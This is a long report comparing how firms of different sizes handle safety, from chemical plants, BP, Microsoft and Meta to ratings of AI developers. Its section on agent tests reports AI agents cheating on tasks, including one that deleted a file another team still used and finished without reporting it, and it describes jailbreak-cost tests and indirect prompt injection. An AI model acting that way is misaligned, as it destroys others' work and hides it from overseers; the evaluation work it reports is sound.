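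Because the researchers compared plants under the same parent, differences between parent companies can't explain the result. It shows that wealth encourages care only when it is at stake. Companies often add subsidiaries as they grow, and Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes newer research in which each extra layer of companies was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. That finding is weaker, because firms with dirtier businesses may have chosen to add more layers. For an AI developer inside a larger group, it matters which company in the group would have to pay for an accident.

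### Large plants and large firms

If a chemical firm grows by enlarging its plants instead of building more, it will have more accidents per plant even if it is just as careful as before. Suppose every group of 100 workers has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year. One firm has a single plant with 1,000 workers, and another has ten plants with 100 workers each. The large plant has about a 10% chance of an accident each year, and each small plant has a 1% chance. Comparing plants makes the first firm look ten times as dangerous, even though the two firms are equally careful, as comparing their total risk would show.

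King and Lenox found that large firms' plants polluted about as much as small firms' plants with similar workforces and lines of business (the correlation between firm size and relative emissions was −0.01). Firms with twice as many workers cut their total emissions faster, by about 1.6 percentage points a year, and plants with twice as many workers by about 1.7. The researchers attribute this to economies of scale, since a large plant can spread the cost of a filter over more output. But neither firm size nor plant size predicted faster improvement relative to similar plants.

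In the study, a firm's emissions fell more after years in which it had more workers than usual for that firm. This could be because growth makes firms cleaner, but it could also be because production fell. A firm at its production peak is likely to produce less the following year, so its emissions will fall even if it takes no more care than before.

The figures for size are also unreliable. King and Lenox had workforce data for only one year and estimated the other years partly from plants' self-reported changes in production. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn that a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. King and Lenox's study can't show whether a chemical firm becomes cleaner as it grows.

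### BP's two disasters and the accident rules

BP was one of the world's largest and best-known companies when an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005 killed more than ten people and injured about 170. Five years later, the blowout of a BP well under the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon caused the largest oil spill in the history of the Gulf of Mexico. BP paid tens of billions of dollars for the spill and survived, so it was not judgment-proof. After Texas City, it also almost certainly knew that an accident would attract attention.

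Finger and Gamper-Rabindran cite official investigations of both disasters. At Texas City, investigators blamed cost-cutting, a failure to invest and pressure from BP's top executives to keep up production. A few weeks before the Gulf blowout, a survey of workers at Transocean, which owned the rig, found that 46% thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. A company can have strong financial reasons to avoid a disaster and still not hear about dangers from the workers who see them. But BP is only one company, and its record can't show that large oil companies are generally less careful than small ones.

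The national commission on the spill recommended that offshore drillers set up their own safety body, modelled on Responsible Care. At the time, nobody had tested whether Responsible Care prevented accidents.

Chemical plants also have to follow government rules, so the studies of Responsible Care measure only what a voluntary code adds to those rules. In 1992 the workplace safety regulator, OSHA, responded to Bhopal with a standard that requires plants handling dangerous chemicals to manage the risk of fires, explosions and leaks. The EPA has a separate programme to protect people nearby. It tightened that programme in 2024, partly by requiring outside audits at plants that had already had an accident. In March 2025, under a new administration, it announced plans to reconsider the changes. The trade association's own certification is a poor substitute for an audit required by law, since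 only about one chemical firm in ten was a member in 1996.

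## Software and internet companies: safety work that grew and was later cut

Microsoft and Facebook (called Meta since 2021) each built a large safety programme after a public failure and later cut part of it. Both have been prominent long enough to provide some evidence about whether a firm that has become careful stays careful. Most studies of drug companies, banks and chemical firms provide little evidence on this because they compare one firm with another.

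### Microsoft's two security campaigns

In 2001 two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread across the internet through flaws in Microsoft's software. On January 15, 2002, the company's chairman, Bill Gates, sent every employee a memo about a programme called Trustworthy Computing. He told them to fix security problems rather than add features when they had to choose. Microsoft then stopped developing Windows for about two months while some 8,500 people took security training and searched the code for flaws. In 2004 it began requiring a series of security checks for most new products. Microsoft counted 24 serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003, compared with 62 for Windows 2000 over the same length of time after release.

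Growth doesn't explain why Microsoft started the Trustworthy Computing programme when it did, since the company had been growing since 1975 and already had yearly revenue of about $28bn. Microsoft was still growing in September 2014 when, during a round of job cuts, it closed Trustworthy Computing as a separate group and moved the remaining staff into other divisions. The compulsory checks continued, so the closure alone doesn't show that Microsoft's products became less secure.

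Better evidence came from a 2023 hack described in the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major hacks for the US government. Hackers linked to China had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, which let them issue digital passes that the email system accepted as proof of identity. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but put this off. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open business and government accounts too. The hackers got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

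The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the hackers, using a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid extra. In 2021 Microsoft had let an employee of a newly acquired company connect a compromised laptop to its network. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the key was stolen. It admitted to the Board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct it until March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly.

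The Board also examined other cloud providers and found that they had security controls Microsoft lacked. This comparison matters because any thorough investigation of a failure will find mistakes, and another company might have looked just as bad under the same scrutiny. Microsoft was one of the largest and richest companies in the world and could have afforded those controls. The Board thought the company had drifted away from the priorities in Gates's memo.

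Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it in May 2024. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told staff to put security ahead of other priorities, much as Gates had 22 years earlier. The company tied part of senior executives' pay to security and gave customers more logs at no extra charge. In September 2024 it said the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the initiative.

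These changes mostly show effort, and it is hard to tell how much safer Microsoft's products have become. In July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after the company's first patch did not fully fix the flaws. That is only one incident, and it involved software that customers run on their own machines. The Board can't check Microsoft's progress because the US government dismissed all the Board's members in January 2025.

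### Facebook's privacy orders and safety staff

In November 2011 Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which had accused it of promising users privacy and then exposing their information. Facebook paid no fine. It agreed to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings and to have an outside firm assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years.

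The assessments did not prevent a much larger scandal. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users, up to 87 million by Facebook's later count, through a personality quiz. Facebook had known of the problem since December 2015, yet its assessor, PwC, had judged Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017.

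In July 2019 the FTC imposed a $5bn penalty on Facebook for breaking the earlier settlement. It was by far the largest privacy penalty anywhere until then, and equaled about 9% of the company's 2018 revenue. That revenue was 15 times its 2011 level, so neither growth nor a signed commitment with outside checks had been enough to prevent the breach. Meta says the number of staff working mainly on privacy then rose from a few hundred in 2019 to more than 3,000 by the end of 2023. The penalty probably contributed to this increase, but the bad publicity and Europe's new privacy law may have too.

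Facebook's safety and moderation staff had begun to grow earlier, after criticism of Russian propaganda during the 2016 US election and of killings that users broadcast live in 2017. The company has published a total for safety and security from time to time:

| Date of the staff figure | People working on safety and security | Revenue that year | People per $1bn of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 10,000 | $41bn | about 250 |
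| End of 2018 | 30,000 | $56bn | about 540 |
| 2021 | 40,000 | $118bn | about 340 |
| January 2024 | 40,000 | $135bn (2023) | about 300 |

The number of people tripled in little more than a year, while revenue grew by 37%. Headcount stayed the same after 2021, while revenue fell slightly in 2022 and then rose well above its 2021 level in 2023. Revenue is only a rough measure of how much there is to check, and better software may have let the same number of people check more.

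The total is also a poor guide to what Meta was cutting. It includes contractors as well as employees, and outsiders can't verify it. Meta cut about 21,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023, including some in safety, but still reported 40,000 people working on safety and security. In September 2022 it disbanded a team that looked for possible harms in new products. In August 2024 it closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to see which posts were spreading.

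On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States. It also loosened its rules on what users could say about immigration and gender, and limited its automatic searches to illegal content and the most serious violations. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, admitted that Meta would catch "less bad stuff". Meta defended the changes by saying that 10–20% of its removals may have been mistakes and that wrongly silencing people is also a harm.

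Meta later reported that mistaken removals in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Meta estimates that share from a sample of what people see, so a fall in user reports would not distort it. Looser rules could lower it, because posts that are now allowed are no longer counted, even if they do as much harm as before.

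### What Europe's privacy law shows about firm size

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018, applies to firms of every size and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. Much of the research on firm size measures how much the law hurt firms' business rather than how well they complied. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covers 6,387 websites and finds that weekly visits were about 10% lower after 18 months, with the losses concentrated among the smallest sites. A small site could have lost visitors because it complied, for example by showing a consent notice that annoyed them. Evidence on small firms' compliance can also be limited. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes one project on smaller firms that relied on 13 interviews and 103 survey responses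 from experts, so it recorded opinions about the law's effects.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied how websites' use of vendors changed after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. Vendors are outside companies that supply websites with services such as advertising, visitor statistics and videos, and often receive visitors' personal data in return. The researchers loaded the home pages of 27,303 popular websites up to 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each page contacted. The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the law took effect and 12.4 a week after.

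Websites mostly dropped smaller vendors. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration by squaring each vendor's percentage share of all links between websites and vendors, then adding up the results. This index rose 17%, from 146 to 171. Without Google and Facebook, it would have fallen by 6%.

A vendor's share can rise while it loses customers. Before the law, Google had 288 of every 1,000 links. A week later, about 851 links remained, and Google had roughly 271 of them. Google lost about 17 links, but its share rose from 28.8% to 31.9% because all the other vendors together lost about 132.

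When a website had used both Google's advertising service and a rival's and dropped only one, it dropped the rival 98.9% of the time. This does not show that Google obeyed the law better than smaller vendors, because websites may have kept Google for earning them more advertising money or being harder to replace. Johnson and colleagues mention better compliance as a possible reason but did not measure it. Some evidence points the other way. In 2018 neither Google nor Facebook had joined the industry's standard system for passing on users' consent choices, which made compliance harder for websites. The French regulator later fined both companies over their use of cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise visitors.

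Even the gain in market share is uncertain. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) reports that the largest providers of tracking software lost about two trackers per website, small providers lost almost none, and concentration did not increase.

The websites' own behaviour is better evidence of how careful they were. Popular sites started with more vendors than other sites, cut more of them in the first week, and then added more back. By the end of 2018, the average site used as many vendors as before the law. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, which may be why the cuts didn't last. However, vendor use had already been growing by about 6% a year, and websites restored only a third of the links to vendors they had cut, so much of the rebound came from new ones.

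Sites with only a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European visitors. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because fines depend on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors risked just as large a fine but had less to gain from collecting those visitors' data.

### Enforcement against very large platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company's duties depend on its size. A platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year what risks it creates and take steps to reduce them. If it doesn't, the European Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide yearly revenue. The Commission's list of these services shows that it removed the adult site Stripchat in May 2025 after its audience fell below the threshold, and the extra duties lapsed four months later. The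 Commission added ChatGPT in August 2026, so OpenAI's growth has brought it new legal duties.

These duties began to apply in 2023, but enforcement was slow. The Commission had yet to impose a sanction as of November 26, 2025, according to the DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (2025). Nine days later it fined X €120m, partly because X's paid blue check marks deceived users (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). It fined the shopping platforms Temu €200m in May 2026 and AliExpress €550m in July.

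Temu's case shows that a company can complete a risk assessment without learning much about its risks. According to Sarah K's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), the Commission found that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping and had not properly examined its own service, including whether its recommendations promoted illegal products.

The Commission had not fined Meta under the Act by early December 2026, but it had obtained some changes. On November 30 it made Meta's promises to simplify the reporting of illegal content legally binding. Users will need two clicks to reach the reporting tools instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) calls the improvement superficial and points out that other problems, such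 as unjustified account suspensions, remain.

Three days later, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission said that this risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Meta can still contest the finding. If the Commission is right, the most likely reason is that removing scam advertisements costs Meta revenue. Large banks and drug companies also did worst where cutting corners was profitable.

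The fines so far are small for a company of Meta's size. Chapman (2026), in *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*, puts Meta's revenue at $650m a day, so a fine as large as AliExpress's would equal about one day's revenue. The maximum fine for Meta would be about $14bn. Chapman argues that fines alone won't change these companies' business models, and that the Commission also needs to specify design changes and have independent monitors check them.

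Enforcement under the Act can't show whether large platforms are more careful than small ones, because the Commission directly supervises only the very large ones. Even among those, the number of users is a poor predictor of which services face formal proceedings. By November 6, 2026, the Commission had opened proceedings against 12 of the 28 services on its list, but against none of Google's five. One of those five is YouTube, which has 417 million users. Google may be more careful, or the Commission may have had other priorities.

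### Scandal, law and growth

Scandal best explains when Microsoft and Facebook expanded their safety work. Both had grown for years without a comparable programme, and both acted soon after a public failure. But the effect of a scandal seems to fade. Microsoft ended its separate security group after 12 years, and Facebook's reported safety staff stopped growing after about four years.

Law may explain where such work survives. Meta ended fact-checking in the United States first and initially kept it in Europe, where the Digital Services Act applies, even though the company had the same resources in both places. Politics may also explain the decision, since Meta announced it two weeks before Donald Trump, a critic of its moderation, returned to the presidency. The websites under the GDPR offer clearer evidence of the law's effect, because they made most of their cuts within days of the legal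 deadline. They also reduced their use of vendors around a French enforcement deadline in 2021.

Growth mainly affects how much a company can spend on safety once it has decided to act. Meta said it spent about $5bn on safety and security in 2023, more than Facebook's revenue in 2011. But it cut CrowdTangle and its fact-checkers even though it could have afforded to keep them.

Microsoft and Facebook are well documented partly because their failures were public. A software company that built good security early and kept it would attract much less attention. These two cases therefore show that careful practice can fade as a company grows, but not how often this happens.

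## How AI developers of different sizes compare today

Five organisations published ratings of AI developers or their models in the second half of 2026. The developers range from start-ups to parts of companies worth trillions of dollars, so readers can use the ratings to compare large and small developers at one point in time, but not to tell whether growth made any developer more careful.

### The Summer 2026 index

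The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine developers. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, news reports, published test results and a survey sent to all nine developers. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people), governance, and information sharing.

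Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew well, and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute turned the grades into numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C and 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six area scores.

| Developer | Score | Grade | Grade for current harms | Published a safety framework | Answered the survey |
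|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- | C- | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No | No |

Even the leaders did poorly by the reviewers' standards. None of the nine developers had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model would help someone cause serious harm, and almost none had its safety tests independently reviewed.

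The scores mostly reflect what developers promise and what they say they do. The institute acknowledges it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Where reviewers could compare a policy with events, the two often didn't match. At OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba, they thought the company's treatment of staff who raised concerns fell short of its policy. The Swiss multinationals that signed the UN Global Compact had a similar gap between what they promised and what they did.

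The five developers that answered the survey had the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering is also one of the 37 indicators, and the survey gave reviewers evidence they lacked for the other four developers. Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba, so its answers could easily have put it ahead.

### Ranking the nine by size

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if the largest developer has the highest score, the second largest has the second highest and so on, −1 if the order is exactly reversed, and around 0 if the orderings are unrelated. For n developers, with d as the difference between a developer's two ranks, the formula is:

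ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The answer depends on whether size means the value of the whole company that owns the developer or the scale of its AI business alone. The values below are rounded and come from stock markets for listed companies and from share sales, funding rounds or mergers for private ones. Revenue is for a full year, or for a shorter period scaled up to a year.

| Developer | Rank by score | Value of the whole company | Rank by value | AI revenue | Rank by AI revenue |
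|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | $380bn (February 2026) | 5 | $14bn (February 2026) | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | $500bn (October 2025) | 4 | $20bn (end of 2025) | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | $3.8tn (end of 2025) | 1 | No comparable figure | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | $1.7tn (end of 2025) | 2 | No comparable figure | 5 |
| Z.ai | 5 | $7bn (January 2026) | 8 | $0.04bn (2024) | 8 |
| Alibaba | 6 | $350bn (end of 2025) | 6 | No comparable figure | 4 |
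| xAI | 7 | $1.25tn (February 2026) | 3 | $0.4bn (third quarter of 2025) | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | No public value | 9 | No comparable figure | 9 |
| Mistral | 9 | $14bn (September 2025) | 7 | $0.4bn (early 2026) | 7 |

Companies with a higher total value tend to score better, but there are big exceptions. The squared rank differences add up to 58, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 348/720, or about 0.52. Anthropic has the highest score but is fifth by value, while xAI is third by value but seventh by score.

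xAI ranks so high by value only because SpaceX bought it in February 2026. The merger valued xAI itself at about $250bn, which would have put it sixth. With that one change, the correlation rises to 0.72, although nobody's safety practices are any different.

When developers are ranked by AI revenue, the squared differences add up to 22 and the correlation is 0.82. The correlation is higher mainly because Anthropic moves up to second and xAI moves down to sixth. But four of these ranks are guesses. Google and Alibaba sell access to their models through much larger businesses, and Meta uses its models mostly to improve its own products. If Meta is ranked last, on the grounds that it earns so little from selling AI, the correlation falls to 0.60.

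With nine cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.70 to differ from zero by the usual statistical standard. The 0.52 is too low, and its rough 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 0.9, so the relationship between size and score could plausibly be anything from slightly negative to very strongly positive. The 0.82 is high enough, but it falls below that threshold if Meta moves to last place. The nine developers also aren't a random sample, since the institute chose them mainly for the capability of their models.

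The result also depends on which grades one uses. Only the current-harms grades come close to measuring outcomes, and their correlation with the value of the whole company is just 0.20. Meta gets a D- for current harms, below Z.ai and Alibaba. One reviewer cited a $375m jury finding over children's safety on Meta's services. The current-harms grades still have a 0.72 correlation with AI revenue, so AI revenue predicts them better than company value does, though the sample is only nine companies.

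### The 2023 White House commitments

A study of more companies gives clearer evidence that the owner's wealth matters little. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. Their promises included testing models before release, sharing information about risks, and protecting unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run.

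*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Apple, then the most valuable company in the world, came last with 13%.

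Within each group, larger companies scored about the same as smaller ones or lower. Among the Forum's members, OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 82%, while the four technology giants averaged 71%. Among the other ten, the six publicly traded companies (Apple, Nvidia, IBM, Salesforce, Adobe and Palantir) averaged 40%, and the four start-ups (Cohere, Inflection, Scale AI and Stability AI) averaged 38%. Without Apple, which had much less time to act on the commitments, the publicly traded companies would average 45%, still far below the Forum's members.

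The companies' average score was lowest for protecting model weights, at 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some may protect their weights well but not say so, because describing security can help an attacker. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to meet two of the three indicators.

Some of the points are weak evidence of care about safety. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Forum membership also helped companies earn one of the 30 indicators, on sharing information about risks, but this explains at most about 3 percentage points of the 33-point gap between members and the rest.

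### How the models behave

Outsiders can also test models directly, and a large policy department gives a company no advantage in these tests. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports what it would cost an attacker to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. Google could easily have afforded safeguards as strong as those of Anthropic, a much smaller company.

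Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* instead measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Gray Swan, a security start-up, tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting this.

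| Developer | Index score | Safeguards in July 2026 | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Claude Fable 5 held | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5), 14.1% (Opus 5) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | GPT-5.6 Sol held | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Gemini 3.1 Pro broke for under $300 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 18.6% (Gemini 4 Hydrogen), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
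| xAI | 0.65 | Grok 4.5 broke for under $300 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Anthropic and OpenAI do well in all three ratings and xAI does badly, but Google's results vary. In the index, Google is close behind OpenAI. In the July test, its safeguards were as easy to break as xAI's, and one of its models cheated more often than Grok. Fixed costs could produce this pattern, since they favour writing documents over work that must be repeated for every new model. Google may also have been unlucky in which of its models outsiders tested.

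Which developer looks best also depends on the behaviour tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Attackers had a 94.3% success rate against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. That model was also the easiest to break of the 24 models in Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, although Nvidia is among the world's most valuable companies.

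The differences within one developer can be as large as those between developers. The cheating rates of Google's models span 55 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. A developer's size, country and founding purpose can't explain such differences, because they are the same for all of its models. The exact figures are uncertain, though. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rate may not differ from Gemini 4 Neon's.

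Smaller developers also differ widely from one another. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. It took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, such as requests for help with fraud or hacking, and gave each one to every model five times in an environment cut off from the internet. On average the models complied in about 15% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). A model from the American start-up Thinking Machines complied in 3.6% of runs, and one from the Chinese start-up MiniMax complied in 44.2%, the highest rate. On average the models complied at least once in five attempts with 28.8% of the requests, while MiniMax's model did so with 68.3%.

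Scores on the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched in December 2026, depend partly on how each model is tested. The index scores models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on similar subjects, since a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that testers reach closed models through the developer's own service, but run open-weight models themselves without separate safety filters. Closed models therefore get credit for their developers' filters. This is a realistic test of what a criminal could do with each model, but it understates the safety of an open model that a hospital or bank runs behind its own filters. Anyone who used the scores to compare large developers with small ones would partly be comparing closed models with open ones.

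### Objections to the ratings

Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's index. It told Axios that the index's method penalises developers of open-weight models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Its business customers adapt the models and add the safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that it is dangerous to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that open models are a check on their power.

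The objection is fair for some indicators. One covers whether a developer stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is nearly impossible once anyone can download the model. But a developer of open models can still publish a safety framework or a policy to protect whistleblowers, and Mistral had published neither. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also release open-weight models, and all three scored higher than Mistral. Openness probably lowered Mistral's score somewhat but wasn't the main reason it failed.

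Critics can also question the reviewers' impartiality. The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the seven reviewers are well known for sharing its concerns. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared recent misbehaviour by AI systems to fire alarms. On the institute's page about the index, the AI researcher David Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

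If the reviewers are too strict with every company, the grades are too low but the ranking is still right. The ranking could be wrong if they favour companies that share their concerns. The index gives credit when a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and when the company supports an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute itself organised. Mistral's leaders tend to play down such risks, so Mistral loses points partly for their opinions. However, Anthropic and OpenAI also did well in the FAR.AI and Gray Swan tests, which the reviewers had no influence on, and xAI's low grades match its results in those tests.

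The firms that test models have potential conflicts of interest. Faisal notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it funds its public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. Gray Swan is also developing new tests with Nvidia, though Nvidia's model did badly in Gray Swan's published results. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both develop models, helped Artificial Analysis draw up the list of risks that accompanies its index.

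A more serious problem for comparing developers by size is that the index and the White House study give credit for publication, which is easy for a large developer. Like large drug companies, large AI developers may be further ahead of small ones in what they publish than in what they do. Behavioural tests avoid this problem, but they measure only what a model does in the test, so they give little evidence of whether the company guards its weights or would delay a dangerous release.

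### Purpose, country and the most capable models

The three developers with the highest scores were all founded by people who worried about the dangers of advanced AI. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its main purpose, and DeepMind's founders discussed the risks before Google bought the company in 2014. The founders' concern fits the scores better than company value does, since Anthropic outranks the more valuable Google and Meta.

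However, xAI is a clear exception. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 after warning for years that AI could threaten humanity, but the index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. The influence of founders' concern is also hard to separate from its later effects, because it may have attracted researchers who wanted to work on safety, and their work may now matter more than the original purpose.

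A developer's country explains less than the average scores in the index suggest. The five American developers average 1.78, the three Chinese ones 0.74, and the only European one scored 0.33. Part of the gap may reflect different habits of disclosure. Chinese developers are subject to binding laws and official standards, while American ones publish voluntary policies. The institute gave reviewers background on Chinese rules to reduce this bias, but that couldn't make up for documents that companies never published. Developers also differ widely within countries. xAI scored below two of the Chinese developers, and the mostly American signatories of the White House commitments scored between 13% and 83%. In the Arena test, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI complied with dangerous requests in 8.4% of runs, about a fifth of MiniMax's rate.

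A focus on the most capable models distinguishes high-scoring companies from low-scoring ones better than size does. It explains why Apple and Nvidia scored much lower than Anthropic on the White House commitments despite being far richer. The four developers in the Future of Life Institute's index that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024 also took the top four places in the index. If membership were unrelated to the scores, the chance of that would be 1 in 126. But these four had already scored well on the White House commitments, so the two results are not fully independent.

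The Forum members' lead has at least three possible explanations. Companies that build the most capable models may meet dangers first and learn to deal with them. They also attract more attention from governments and the press. Or the Forum may have admitted companies that were already more careful, since it asks members to show a strong commitment to safety. As with the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, membership alone is not a reliable sign of care.

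xAI again makes the first two explanations less convincing, because it builds highly capable models and gets a great deal of attention.

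## How the same AI developers have changed as they grew

OpenAI and Anthropic are the best developers to follow over time because both grew very fast and published a good deal about their safety work. The revenue figures below come from the companies' executives and are rounded. Except for February 2026, each is an annualized figure for the end of the year.

| Year | OpenAI's revenue | Changes at OpenAI | Anthropic's revenue | Changes at Anthropic |
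|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2bn | Promises 20% of its computing power for alignment research | $0.1bn | Publishes a safety framework with a pause commitment |
| 2024 | $6bn | Disbands the team that was due to receive it | $1bn | Revises the framework and keeps the commitment |
| 2025 | $20bn | Allows itself to relax safeguards if a rival does | $9bn | Applies stricter safeguards to a model for the first time |
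| 2026 | No comparable figure | Pauses training twice and monitors much more of it | $14bn (February) | Drops the unconditional pause commitment, then gives outside evaluators wide access |

Both companies' revenue rose every year, but neither became steadily more or less careful about safety. Explaining each change requires looking at what happened just before it.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

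In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never got anything close to that. About six people familiar with its work told him that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%.

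Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, gave a similar account publicly when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team that month and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

The promise was too vague for anyone to check. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team very little until mid-2026 and still been on schedule.

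Even if OpenAI had kept the promise generously, the promised share of its computing capacity would have shrunk as the company grew. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that its capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 total. The share may have been somewhat higher, because "secured" compute could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet installed.

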